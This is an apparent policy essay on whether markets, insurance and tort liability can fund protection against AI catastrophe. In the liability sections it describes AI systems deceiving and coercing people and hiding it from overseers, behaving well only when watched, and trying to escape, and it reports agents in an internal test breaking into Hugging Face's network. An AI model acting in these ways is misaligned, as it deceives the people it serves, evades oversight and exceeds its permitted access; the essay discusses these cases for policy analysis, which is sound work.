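The libertarian writers Morris and Linda Tannehill proposed in 1970 that insurance companies should pay for national defence. The companies would insure customers against injury by foreign states and pay for the defence out of what they saved in claims. Friedman shows that defence would remain a public good under this scheme, so people would not buy it for themselves. An insurer that pays for defence must charge more than the remaining risk justifies. Everyone in the area is equally safe, so a customer does better to buy from a company that pays for no defence, or to go uninsured. The insurer that pays for defence loses all its customers and goes bankrupt.

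The same thing happens with the invented developer. A firm with 1 million clients that paid for the precaution would spend $500 million to save them $5 million. To break even, it needs 100 million clients, half of everyone at risk. If it has that many and also insures them against the catastrophe, it must charge each client $10 a year, $5 for the precaution and $5 for expected claims. A rival that doesn't pay for the precaution can offer the same cover for $5, because the precaution has halved the risk to its clients too. If half the first firm's clients leave, it must charge the rest $15 each, and more of them will leave. Even a firm that insured all 200 million people at risk would have to charge $7.50, while a newcomer could charge $5.

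Friedman points out that insurers would benefit from a new precaution because they would already have sold policies priced for a high risk and would then pay claims at a lower one. An insurer with 100 million one-year catastrophe policies, sold at $10 each, would gain $500 million if someone introduced the precaution the day after the sale. That would pay for the precaution's first year, but at renewal a rival would offer a lower price.

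He suggests that local defence organisations might combine to defend a whole country if they had permanent endowments and did not depend on customers who could leave. The state might lead to their creation by selling tax exemptions to whole communities, each of which would need a body to collect the payment. The idea is ingenious, but it would take fifty or a hundred years, the same period over which he imagines private institutions replacing the rest of government.

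He also thinks people might donate the money. They tip taxi drivers they will never see again, and around 1970 Americans paid about $2 billion a year in tips of all kinds, or some $10 a head. The precaution would cost $2.50 a head, so a similar feeling of obligation could more than cover it. Tipping is probably the most hopeful comparison for private protection against a modest risk, but passengers tip their driver face to face, and most people will never meet anyone who reduces a risk from AI.

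Friedman concludes that these methods may be able to finance defence, but says his arguments do not prove that they will. If they failed, he would not abolish the last tax-funded army. He would still consider the government a gang of bandits, but one that kept worse bandits away, and he would rather pay taxes "to Washington than to Moscow". He would keep trying to develop voluntary replacements. He accepts that the same reasoning applies in varying degrees to other public goods.

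### Murphy's large clients

The economist Robert Murphy thinks that insurers can pay for defence. His *Private defence* describes a stateless society of 10 million people with $1 trillion of insured lives and property and a 10 percent chance each year of being conquered. Insurers must collect $100 billion a year, or $10,000 a person, to cover expected claims. Then an insurer called Ace spends $40 billion on an army, which cuts that chance to 0.5 percent. Its expected claims fall to $5 billion, so it can charge $5,000 a person and still make $5 billion in profit.

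Murphy anticipates a free-riding rival, which he calls Moocher Insurance. Moocher spends nothing on the army but has the same low claims, so on his figures it could break even at $500 a person, a tenth of Ace's price. He admits this reasoning is "perfectly valid", but he thinks it wouldn't matter much because most of the money for defence would come from large customers, such as the owners of factories, skyscrapers and power plants. Ace could offer them long contracts at a low rate that took effect only if enough of them signed. He concedes that this remedy is rather vague, but trusts the shareholders of rich companies to see that their own decisions affect whether an army exists.

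This does help when a few customers would bear most of the losses. Suppose that 100 large companies would bear 80 percent of the damage from the invented catastrophe. The precaution saves each of them $8 million a year and costs each $5 million if they all share the bill. A group of 100 companies can negotiate, which 200 million people cannot do. Even so, a company that stays out while the others buy still gets the $8 million benefit without paying the $5 million, and as many as 37 could stay out with the precaution still worth buying for the rest. Ace might insist that all 100 sign, but then any one of them could hold out for better terms. Companies do form such groups, though, so the approach is not hopeless.

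If a catastrophe mostly killed people, as an engineered disease might, there would be no such group of large payers. Murphy also expects a few dominant firms to handle defence for each large region, which is the concentration Friedman feared. A firm would have to protect half the population to pay for the precaution out of its own clients' gains, and those clients would then have to worry about the firm as well as the developer.

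### Hummel on why people contribute anyway

Hummel (1990), in *National Goods Versus Public Goods*, sides with Friedman against funding defence through insurance. If people want the insurance, a competitor that doesn't provide defence can sell it to them for less. Hummel finds that some kind of legal monopoly kept such competitors out in every successful case of bundling that the economist Mancur Olson had collected.

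His main argument is that free-riding is a problem for the state too, as Friedman said of the airlines and their passengers. Small groups that organise can also get the state to spend other people's money on them. A government has much stronger reasons to defend itself than to defend its subjects. With AI, a few developers could lobby for lenient rules more easily than 200 million people could lobby for strict ones.

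Hummel asks why anyone overcomes the free-rider problem. Neither the volunteers who fought at Concord in 1775 nor the campaigners against slavery could charge the people who benefited. Members of the American Civil Liberties Union and the National Rifle Association pay to defend rights that non-members also enjoy. If everyone behaved as the theory of free-riding predicts, he says, these organisations would disband.

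He offers two explanations. The first is that people care about justice and liberty for their own sake and like to feel that they have done the right thing, as when someone refuses to litter despite knowing it will make no visible difference. The second is that repeated dealings change what is rational. If Bob and Sally decide only once whether to pay for a radio station, each does better by not paying, but if they face the same choice every year, each may pay so long as the other does.

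These are real cases, and they show that comparing $5 with $500 million isn't enough to tell whether people will pay. But cooperation can take a long time to develop. Hummel himself says free-riding has made the progress of civilisation "so painfully slow", and slavery lasted for millennia before the abolitionists won. Repetition helps when people can see who failed to pay and respond the next time. Five developers might be able to monitor each other like this, but 200 million customers cannot, and after a bad enough catastrophe nobody would have another chance to respond.

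### Paying people to sign

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, improves on Friedman's contract by paying people for their willingness to sign. An entrepreneur promises to supply a public good if enough people contribute. If too few do, he refunds those who contributed and pays them a bonus. In his simplest case, quoted in *High Fixed Costs and Public Goods*, ten people each value the good at $100. It costs $800, so each must pay $80.

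Suppose that the bonus is $5 and that the contract needs all ten people. One of them, Alice, faces these results:

| | The other nine all contribute | At least one of the others does not |
|---|---|---|
| Alice contributes | $100 − $80 = $20 | $5 bonus |
| Alice does not contribute | $0 | $0 |

Alice does better by contributing, whatever the others do, which economists call a dominant strategy. The same is true for everyone else, so they all contribute and the entrepreneur never has to pay the bonus. An ordinary crowdfunding contract, with refunds but no bonus, would leave her with nothing in the right-hand column whether or not she signed. She might then not bother to sign, and if everyone expected the others not to sign, the project would fail.

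Dominant assurance contracts have some experimental support. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) cites a test by Cason and Zubrickas in which the contracts increased the supply of public goods, and Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) reports that refund bonuses have worked in laboratory experiments. *Making Markets Work Better* suggests that the contracts might fund bridges, harbours and canals, but says that fleets and armies may need different institutions.

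A precaution against AI catastrophe is closer to the fleet. Alice's choice is easy because the good depends on her signature. Suppose instead that a contract raises the $500 million by seeking $4 from each of 125 million people. If Alice expects at least 125 million others to sign, she keeps the full $5 benefit by staying out and only $1 of it by signing, so signing is no longer always her best choice. The entrepreneur would also owe $120 million in bonuses if 120 million people signed and the contract failed, even at just $1 each. He could require everyone's signature, but then a few hundred refusals would make the contract fail.

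The entrepreneur also has to know what people value. *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* argues that these contracts cannot raise much money under most realistic conditions, because it is hard to identify many people who value the good above some minimum. Tabarrok has the entrepreneur's profit growing in proportion to the number of consumers, but the analysis finds that it grows with the square root of that number when their values are uncertain, so a hundred times as many consumers would bring only ten times the profit. It also suggests that very capable AI might make the contracts work better by predicting what people want, though a society that needs protection from such AI may not want to wait for it.

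### Which protections need everyone

So far the precaution has been something one developer does. Other protections depend on people's contributions in different ways, and the economist Jack Hirshleifer named two of the extreme cases. In a *weakest-link* good, the smallest effort determines how safe everyone is. If each resident of a low island builds the sea wall along his own stretch of coast, the water comes in where the wall is lowest. In a *best-shot* good, only the greatest effort counts, as when several batteries fire at one missile and a single hit is enough.

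Basic safety research is mostly a best-shot good. If one team finds a reliable way to control powerful systems and publishes it, every developer can use it. A single rich company or donor may therefore pay for everyone if it values the research at more than its whole cost. But the funder pays up front and rivals get much of the benefit, so Trout expects competing developers to do too little exploratory research, which is also the usual argument for public grants. Car insurance is an encouraging precedent for joint funding, though Trout calls such cooperation the exception. Insurers jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars survive crashes, because a few large insurers can agree more easily than hundreds of millions of drivers.

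Restraint is a weakest-link good, because if four developers hold back a dangerous system and the fifth releases it, the restraint of the other four does not make the public safer. This can happen even when all five mean well. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, the chance that at least one of them releases it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. Trout calls this the unilateralist's curse. A protection firm would therefore have to pay or restrain all five developers, since paying only one to take care would do little to reduce the risk.

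One competent inspector can monitor a developer on behalf of all the protection firms, so there is little point in 10,000 firms each sending their own. But a developer whom nobody inspects can still cause the catastrophe. The firms would have to share the cost of inspecting every developer, and each firm would like to read the others' reports without paying.

Software security involves a further difficulty, which the economists Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal call *interdependent security*. In their best-known example, airlines transfer luggage to one another, so a careful airline can still take on a bomb that a careless one missed. Suppose two companies with connected computers would each lose $10 million in an attack. An unprotected company has a 20 percent chance of being attacked directly and a 50 percent chance of passing an attack on to the other. Protection stops direct attacks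 and costs $1.5 million.

If the partner has protection, buying it cuts a company's chance of loss from 20 percent to zero, which saves $2 million, more than the price. If the partner has none, buying it cuts the chance only from 60 percent to 50 percent, which saves $1 million, less than the price. Each company will therefore buy protection if it expects the other to, but not otherwise. A protection firm could make a large profit by signing both, since $3 million of protection would prevent $12 million of expected losses. It could make each contract conditional on the other, and with only two companies, neither could go without protection unnoticed.

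| Protection | Whose effort matters | Can the seller leave out people who do not pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety research | The most successful team | No |
| Restraint in releasing dangerous systems | Every developer | No |
| Monitoring of developers | At least one good inspector for each developer | Reports can stay private, but the safety they bring cannot |
| Software patches | One supplier writes the patch, and every user must install it | From the patch, but not from the benefit of safer neighbours |
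| Shelters and private stores | Each household | Yes |

### Protection that a firm can withhold

Murphy's last reply to Moocher is that a private army need not defend everybody. Its warships would escort only paying customers' ships, and its anti-aircraft guns would cover only regions where customers owned property. Friedman similarly argues that an American defence agency could leave Hawaii outside its nuclear umbrella until the large landowners there agreed to pay.

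Some protection against AI also goes only to the clients who pay for it. A firm can sell a client secure computers, a stock of medicine or a place in a shelter. A developer whose model is unusually good at finding software flaws can give selected defenders early access, so that they can repair their systems before attackers obtain anything comparable. A bank has a strong reason to pay for this access, and the developer can refuse banks that don't pay. Early access is therefore among the easiest of the protections considered here for a market to provide.

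Private protection still helps some outsiders. If the company with early access makes an operating system, its repairs reach millions of users who paid nothing. A hospital is also safer when the firms connected to it are secure. But other outsiders may become more exposed. Attackers who find the large banks well defended may turn to small ones, and they can learn from news of a repair what flaw to look for in systems whose owners have not yet installed it.

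If firms can charge only for protection they can withhold, they may also sell a more expensive kind than necessary. Suppose that a shelter would cut a person's expected loss in the invented catastrophe from $10 a year to $5, and costs $4 a year. All 200 million people at risk would have reason to buy one, for a total of $800 million a year. The developer's precaution would save the same amount for $500 million, but firms can't withhold it from people who don't pay.

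## Harms too large for the developer to pay

A developer that expected to pay for all the harm from a catastrophe would buy the precaution to save its own money, and nobody would have to collect $5 each from 200 million people. The victims' protection firms would only need to bill the developer. This can fail because nobody knows whom to bill, or because the developer cannot pay. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* that scholars have used the same terms for these two different problems. Suppose for now that everyone can tell at once whose system caused a disaster, and the only difficulty is the size of the harm.

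### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call someone *judgment-proof* when he cannot pay in full the damages he owes. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell worked out how this changes behaviour. A man with $30,000 treats an accident that does $100,000 of damage like one that does $30,000, because he loses everything either way. An electric company with $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and may then spend too little on running it safely.

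Let *x* be what a company spends on care, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *L* the loss if the accident happens. Society does best if the company chooses the *x* that minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *L*.

But a company with assets *y* smaller than *L* can lose only *y*. If it cares only about its expected wealth, it minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *y*

instead. An accident costs it less than it costs everyone else, so it spends less on preventing one. Shavell shows that under strict liability a company with few enough assets spends nothing at all.

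The hypothetical developer owns $100 billion and could do $2 trillion of harm. Without the precaution, its expected payment is $100 billion × 1/1,000 = $100 million a year. The precaution halves this to $50 million. It is worth $1 billion a year to the public, but it saves the developer only $50 million and costs $500 million. The developer would need $1 trillion in assets that victims could collect before the precaution saved it as much as it cost.

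| Assets the victims can reach | Expected payment without the precaution | Expected payment with it | Saving per year | Worth $500 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million | No |
| $500 billion | $500 million | $250 million | $250 million | No |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million | Just |
| $2 trillion | $2 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | Yes |

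A negligence rule works somewhat better if the court knows about the precaution and counts it as proper care. A developer that takes the precaution then owes nothing even if the catastrophe happens, so it saves the full $100 million, and it needs assets of only $500 billion for the precaution to be worthwhile. But Hanson wants strict liability for runaway AI because he thinks courts cannot judge what proper care is. A developer that had satisfied the court would also not be liable for the remaining 1-in-2,000 risk.

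Trout mentions an effect in the other direction, which the economist T. Randolph Beard noticed. A company that might go bankrupt gets its precautions at a discount, because victims might have taken the money anyway. For the invented developer, the discount is the $500 million cost multiplied by the 1-in-2,000 chance of losing everything, or $250,000. The effect matters for frequent accidents but hardly at all for rare ones.

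The developer has little reason to insure itself either. Full insurance would cost $2 billion a year at a fair price, and $1.9 billion of that would pay for harm that the developer would otherwise leave uncompensated. It would therefore be better off without insurance unless the law required it.

Trout reports strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect from studies of environmental damage. Shavell considers several remedies and finds a flaw in each. For example, a state could forbid a dangerous activity to anyone who owns less than a minimum amount. Suppose a chemical plant could do several million dollars of harm, but its expected harm is about $100,000. An owner willing to pay $100,000 ought to run the plant, but a rule requiring $2 million in assets would stop him if he had less. Shavell repeats the objection in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005).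 In the invented case, the minimum would be $1 trillion, so only a handful of the world's richest companies could develop AI.

Courts could also hold the company's shareholders liable, though Rothbard's rule that nobody pays for a wrong someone else committed would probably protect them. A state could also imprison the company's managers, who may fear prison even when the company has nothing left to lose.

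### What developers could pay

In 2025 Trout asked whether AI developers could survive a bill for $20 billion, roughly the most that insurers would cover for any one company. He thought the bill was extremely unlikely to ruin Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, which each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere might well go bankrupt. Anthropic could perhaps raise the money from investors. OpenAI's fate was hard to predict, because it was valued at $300 billion but was losing billions of dollars a year, and nobody knew whether its backers would invest more after a disaster or try to sell. xAI looked safer than its revenue suggested, because it had a very large supercomputer and the backing of the world's richest man.

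Trout concluded, to his own surprise, that other problems in the industry, such as the race for market share, matter more than developers' inability to pay for the largest harms. He doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave much differently if they had to keep $20 billion or even $80 billion in cash in case of an accident. He also notes that the standard model includes only a company's present assets, not the profits it hopes to make later.

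He is probably right about a $20 billion accident. But the hypothetical catastrophe is a hundred times larger, and by one estimate the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. A company that could easily pay $20 billion might be no more able than a start-up to pay for harm on that scale.

A developer's valuation might rise far above the $300 billion that OpenAI had reached in 2025. A company valued at $1.4 trillion would have more than the $1 trillion that the hypothetical precaution requires, if it could pay its full value to its victims.

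A developer could not pay anything close to its valuation in compensation. A valuation is what investors think a company's future profits are worth, and a developer whose system had just done $2 trillion of damage might not have much profit ahead of it. Trout described OpenAI's assets in 2025 as mostly intangibles, such as algorithms, and the skills of its staff. Algorithms may sell for little in a bankruptcy, and the staff can leave for a rival because California does not enforce noncompete agreements.

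A developer's inability to pay weakens deterrence less than it weakens compensation, because if the catastrophe wiped out the company's valuation, its owners would bear that loss whether or not the victims were compensated. Suppose that companies worth $800 billion and $1.4 trillion each faced the invented risk. The precaution would save the first company's owners $400 million a year in expected losses and the second's $700 million, so only the second would pay $500 million for it. This deterrent is not very reliable, since a company might refuse the precaution one year and take it the next only because investors had become more optimistic.

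Even the richer company would spend too little to prevent a larger harm. If the harm were $16 trillion, halving the risk would be worth $8 billion a year to the public but still only $700 million to the owners. A high valuation may also make the company more reckless. If investors value it for its chance of being first to build a very powerful system, a precaution that delays it by a few months could cost the owners far more than $700 million.

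### Hanson's formula for near misses

Hanson proposed in *Foom Liability* that if a company can't pay for a catastrophe, a court might make it pay for smaller accidents that could have become one. In his scenario of runaway AI, the system's values change as it improves itself, its owners notice too late, and it kills everyone. Since so much has to go wrong, he thinks there should be many more cases in which only some of it does. The system might try to hide its plans and fail, or escape but lack the ability to do much damage. A developer that had to pay heavily for those near misses would work hard to avoid them, which should also make the worst case less likely.

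His formula for the damages is

*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N*.

*H* is the harm to the victims, and *M* is a fixed sum greater than zero, which ensures that a close call costs something even if it hurt almost nobody. *F* is a multiplier greater than one. *N* counts how many of these eight conditions helped to cause the harm:

- The system was improving itself.
- It was acting as an agent.
- It had a wide scope of tasks.
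- It deceived people intentionally.
- Its owner monitored it negligently.
- Its values changed greatly.
- It fought its owners for control of itself.
- It stole property from people other than its owners.

Suppose that an AI agent with a wide range of duties deceives people and steals $10 million from strangers. That meets four conditions. If *M* is also $10 million and *F* is 3, the developer owes $20 million × 3⁴ = $1.62 billion. The result depends very heavily on *F*, which Hanson leaves open:

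| Conditions met | Damages if *F* = 2 | Damages if *F* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20 million | $20 million |
| Four | $320 million | $1.62 billion |
| Eight | $5.12 billion | $131 billion |

With eight conditions and an *F* of 3, the near miss alone would bankrupt the invented developer.

Hanson is less worried than many about a sudden AI catastrophe, and he wanted a rule that would do a lot of good if the danger is real and little harm if it isn't. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is far more worried, said he could see it helping if it applied worldwide. Hanson later added that victims should get only part of the money, with the rest going to a much broader group, because full payment might make someone want an AI system to rob him.

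A fixed formula would suit private arbitration because the firms protecting a developer and its potential victims could agree on *M* and *F* beforehand, and an arbitrator would then only have to count. But a high *F* protects everyone, including people who pay nothing for it, so a protection firm has little reason to make concessions to get one.

### Weil's punitive damages

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, would base damages on the risk the developer took. He gives the example of an AI system that runs a trial of a dangerous new drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. The drug makes 100 participants ill, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a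 catastrophe costing $1 trillion.

The ordinary damages are 100 × $100,000 = $10 million. The court adds punitive damages equal to the expected cost of the catastrophe, which is $1 trillion × 0.002 = $2 billion. Each of the 100 participants receives $100,000 for the injury and $20 million in punitive damages. The developer has then paid for the risk of a catastrophe that never happened.

This would also greatly reduce the free-rider problem, because 100 people with $20 million each at stake will easily find someone to represent them, while 200 million people with $10 each at stake will not organise. In a society like medieval Iceland, where a victim could sell his claim, a protection firm could buy these claims and pursue the developer for profit. That incentive would shrink if most of the money went elsewhere, as Hanson suggests. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from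 Artificial Intelligence*, Weil also considers sending part of the money to an AI safety fund.

The scheme can work exactly as intended for the invented developer. The developer's own $100 billion covers $100 million of the $2 billion in expected harm each year, so damages for near misses have to cover the other $1.9 billion. If near misses happen once every ten years on average, the damages for each should be $19 billion. A precaution that halved the chance of both near misses and the catastrophe would save the developer $950 million a year in expected damages for near misses and $50 million a year in expected damages for the catastrophe. The total saving equals the $1 billion a year that the precaution is worth to the public, so the developer would take it.

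But the developer also has to be able to pay for the near misses. If they happened only once a century, the damages would have to be $190 billion, nearly twice what it owns. Near misses therefore have to be at least 19 times as common as the catastrophe. This is plausible in the invented case, but the approach can't work for a developer with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing everyone. At $10 million a life, the expected harm is $80 trillion a year, so a $100 billion company would have to pay 800 times what it owns every year.

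### Whether near misses come first

In the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Daniel Filan raised the worry that a very capable system might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it, with no smaller disasters in between. Weil replied that smaller disasters could still happen, because a system might have ambitious goals but not be good enough to achieve them, or might care so little about the distant future that it doesn't mind getting caught. Even if one system would give no warning, a very similar one might, so a developer that can't tell in advance which kind it has built still has reason to be careful.

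According to Weil, near misses don't have to happen for the scheme to work, as long as developers expect to pay for them if they do. Filan thought that ten cases would still be better than one, because juries vary and not everyone sues. Weil agreed, at the risk of sounding callous about the victims. Elsewhere, Weil concedes that the scheme would not work very well if the people running AI companies expected near misses to be rare, because they could then ignore it.

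The most dangerous systems may have fewer near misses per catastrophe than clumsy ones, which also weakens Hanson's argument that there should be many near misses. A scenario with many steps can stop early at many points, but a system that can hide its plans well may also be likely to succeed at the later steps.

Near misses also need to have the same causes as the catastrophe. Suppose that for $100 million a year the invented developer could prevent every near miss without making the catastrophe any less likely, perhaps by training its systems to behave well whenever anyone might catch them. It would save $1.9 billion a year in damages and have almost no reason left to buy the real precaution. Weil raises a version of this worry, and would put the largest punitive damages on accidents whose prevention would also do the most to prevent a catastrophe. That is the right principle, but a court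 could apply it only if experts already understood what causes both the accidents and the catastrophe. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that small harms reliably connected with large ones will be easy to find.

Developers would have a strong reason to hide near misses. Weil's patients know that they are ill, but if a system tries to escape during a test and an engineer stops it, nobody outside the company is harmed or has grounds to sue. The economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell have argued that punitive damages should be higher when wrongdoers often escape liability. If only half of the invented developer's near misses came to light, the damages for each one discovered would have to be $38 billion instead of $19 billion. If fewer than about one in five did, the damages would exceed everything the company owned. Higher damages would also give developers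 more reason to hide the next near miss, or to pay victims privately to keep quiet.

### What a court could award

An arbitrator or a jury would have to decide whether the chance of a catastrophe had been 0.2 percent or 0.02 percent. In Weil's example, the developer would owe $2 billion at the higher estimate and $200 million at the lower. Trout expects such estimates to be improvised and to vary widely, so developers might consider good lawyers a more reliable investment than safety. Weil replies that anyone who regulates AI has to estimate the risk, and that a jury at least does so after seeing how a particular system failed. He thinks even quite inaccurate jury estimates are acceptable as long as they are not consistently too high or too low, because developers respond to what they expect to pay on average.

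The last point fails when the awards are large. Suppose the correct sum is $90 billion and juries are equally likely to award $10 billion or $170 billion. The average award is right, but a developer with $100 billion pays either $10 billion or $100 billion, for an average of $55 billion. The average payment is too low because the developer gets the full benefit when a jury awards too little but can't pay the full amount when a jury awards too much.

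American law is a further obstacle. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which few victims of an AI accident could prove. They also worry about fairness to the defendant when punitive damages are many times the ordinary ones, and in the drug trial they are 200 times as large. On AXRP, Weil called it a modest step for courts to apply strict liability to AI development, as they do to other abnormally dangerous activities. Dropping the requirement of malice or recklessness would be a much bigger step. He does not expect courts to take it, since they did not when Polinsky and Shavell argued for it, and he considers them much more prestigious than himself. A state legislature could drop the requirement by statute. Developers would then know the rule before anything went wrong, which matters because the scheme works by making them expect to pay.

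Private arbitrators would not have to follow American precedents, but they would need the developer's consent. The protection firms David Friedman describes would rather arbitrate than fight over a television, but a developer facing a $2 billion award for $10 million of harm could justify spending heavily to resist it. The developer would presumably also have asked its protection firm to refuse any arbitrator who made such awards. The courts Rothbard proposes would not make them, because the victims cannot show that the developer caused a catastrophe that never happened.

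*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a more limited version, in which developers would be strictly liable, up to a fixed amount, for harm from events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. Courts would still have to identify near misses, but they would not have to put a price on the harm that might have followed.

### Making the other developers pay

If one developer cannot pay for a catastrophe, its rivals might pay the rest. Courts already do something like this when several companies contribute to the same injury. Suppose one company trains a model, a second adapts it and a third sells it. In most American states, the victim can collect the full damages from the richest one, which then has to recover the others' shares from them.

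*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Ben Gil Friedman, 2025) proposes that a developer that causes more harm than it can pay for should pay until it has nothing left, and that all the other developers should then cover the remainder, even if they had nothing to do with the harm. In a summary for Oxford Law Blogs (2025), Friedman says he modelled the scheme on the associations through which American insurers cover the claims of insurers that fail. Riskier developers would owe larger shares, and he suggests estimating riskiness from the computing power they use, the size of their models and their revenue from AI.

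Each developer would then have a reason to watch the others. Developers might agree to let outsiders audit them, or form a mutual insurance company that gave better cover to safer members, as many large American law firms have done despite competing for clients. They might also share their safety research, since a rival's accident would cost them money. A few developers could agree on these measures far more easily than 200 million people could, and they already know more about AI than anyone they might hire to inspect it.

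However, the scheme needs rich members. Suppose five developers like the invented one are each worth $100 billion, and each has its own 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $2 trillion catastrophe. Together they can pay $500 billion. If one of them takes the precaution, it saves itself $50 million a year and saves the other four $200 million between them. The total of $250 million is half of what the precaution costs, so they would not pay for it even if they cooperated perfectly. If they were worth $200 billion each, they would just break even. But if Alphabet and Microsoft, whose shares are worth trillions, belonged to the group, it could cover the whole harm, and the precaution would save the group $1 billion a year. The richer members would then have good reason to make sure the invented developer took it, if necessary by paying for it themselves.

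The other members might struggle to make a reckless member listen, because its own expected payment is the same as before and it may resent rivals who ask to see its research. Friedman thinks that genuine safety agreements would probably survive American competition law, and he would add an explicit exemption to remove any doubt. The exemption would need to be narrow, because rivals who agree on safety can also agree on prices or on keeping newcomers out.

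Careful developers have better grounds for complaint. Suppose that one of the five takes no risks and must cover only 5 percent of what the others cannot pay. If a rival causes the catastrophe and goes bankrupt with $1.9 trillion still owing, the careful developer owes $95 billion, nearly everything it has. With four risky rivals, there is about a 1-in-250 chance of this each year, however careful it is. Its share might also be more than 5 percent, since computing power and revenue measure a developer's size and indicate very little about how carefully it works. Some careful developers might leave the industry, leaving a group that is riskier and less able to pay.

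Friedman considers a different objection, that developers will be less careful if their rivals share the cost of their mistakes. His main version gives them no reason to be less careful, because a developer loses everything before its rivals pay. He has doubts about this version, since a bankrupt developer might have been close to an important safety discovery, or might sell its assets to someone less scrupulous. If rivals paid sooner, he would have the developer repay them over time. He also points out that developers can already leave the cost of their mistakes to the public. This is also a reasonable answer to a careful developer who objects to paying for a rival's catastrophe. Paying is hard on that developer, but the victims did nothing wrong either, and they had much less chance of preventing the catastrophe.

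Developers would probably not set up such a scheme unless someone made them. The law firms in a mutual share liabilities they already have, whereas this scheme would give each developer a new one. Friedman would create the scheme by statute, and he says it would have little effect if courts rarely found developers liable. The scheme could itself make such findings rarer. Each developer would want to expose a careless rival before a catastrophe, but afterwards all of them would save money if the court decided that no developer's system had caused it, and they would employ most of the people able to work out whose system had.

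## How AI-caused harms are traced and where tracing fails

To trace a harm to an AI developer, someone has to notice the harm, reconstruct what happened, connect it to a particular model, find out who was running that model, and then convince a court or an arbitrator. Different people hold the evidence for each step, and much of the most useful evidence is on the developer's own computers.

### Who holds the evidence

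| Step | What investigators need | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Signs that something has gone wrong | The victim, but sometimes only the developer |
| Technical evidence | A record of what the system did | The victim, and other companies whose servers the system used |
| Link to a model | The requests, the outputs and the version of the model | The developer if it hosts the model, otherwise whoever ran the copy |
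| Link to a person or firm | Accounts, payments and instructions | The developer, the cloud company and the deployer |
| Legal proof | Evidence that meets the court's standard, and a rule that makes someone liable | The claimant, who must get most of it from the others |

A *deployer* is a business that builds a product on someone else's model. It may hold evidence that the developer lacks, such as records of what its own software did with the model's answers. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for deployers, advises that when OpenAI's monitoring blocks a request, they keep the request and response IDs and records of the tools the model called.

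In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) argues that opaque systems and long supply chains put injured people at a persistent disadvantage in obtaining evidence. The European Commission acknowledged this problem in its proposed AI Liability Directive, which the EU never adopted.

The responsible party escapes if any one step fails. If each of the five steps independently succeeds 80 percent of the time, the chance that they all succeed is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. Making one step certain raises that chance only to 41 percent. The chance that all the steps succeed is the *p* in Nozick's formula for deterrence.

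### Five kinds of failure

Sometimes the activity is visible but the actor is unknown. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who found likely traces of AI agents on at least 14 websites. They could read what the agents had posted, but for most of the sites they could not tell which company, if any, had been running the agents. Many of these finds have not been independently confirmed.

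In other cases people see the damage without realising that AI played a part in it. In May 2026, AI agents began posting on DseWiki, a nearly dormant German wiki for programmers. According to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison, a human moderator cleaned up the posts as spam on 2 June. The posts looked like ordinary spam, so nobody had a reason to look for an AI developer.

A harm can also have many contributors. Tran imagines a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on a freely available American model, and the chatbot gives people false health information. The company that offered the chatbot is easy to identify, but the foreign model maker's liability is legally unsettled. Complete records would show what each company did, but a court would still need a rule for dividing the damages between them.

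Delayed or diffuse harms can be hard to trace. Suppose that 10 million people rely on an AI medical adviser, and that its mistakes add 100 missed diagnoses of serious illness to the 50,000 these people would have had this year anyway. Chance could easily move the yearly total by a couple of hundred, so the extra cases would not stand out. Even if researchers established the number of extra cases, the probability that the adviser had caused any particular patient's missed diagnosis would be 100 in 50,100, or about 0.2 percent. An ordinary civil court requires a probability of more than 50 percent, and Rothbard's standard is far higher.

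Finally, a catastrophe could leave no court to hear a claim or nobody to bring one. An AI system might help someone release an engineered disease that killed most of a country's people, including its judges and the staff of its protection firms. Even if a complete record of the system's part survived on a server abroad, it might be of no use to the victims because nobody could bring or hear their claim. Better records help most when the actor is unknown or nobody has noticed that an AI system was involved.

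### The attack on Hugging Face

Investigators traced AI agents in two incidents in 2026, and in both, OpenAI's own records linked the harm to the company.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its network. The company had detected the intrusion itself earlier that week. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events, which the company analysed in hours with the help of AI. Hugging Face therefore had good evidence for the first two steps, but it did not know which model the attacker had used, or even whether it was a commercial model or one that anybody could download.

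OpenAI did not know at first that it was responsible either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). An internal monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents had carried out the attack, and it said so publicly the next day. The agents had been taking a cybersecurity test inside the company. According to OpenAI (2026), one of the models was a research prototype that the company never meant to release, so outsiders had no earlier examples of its behaviour to compare with the attack.

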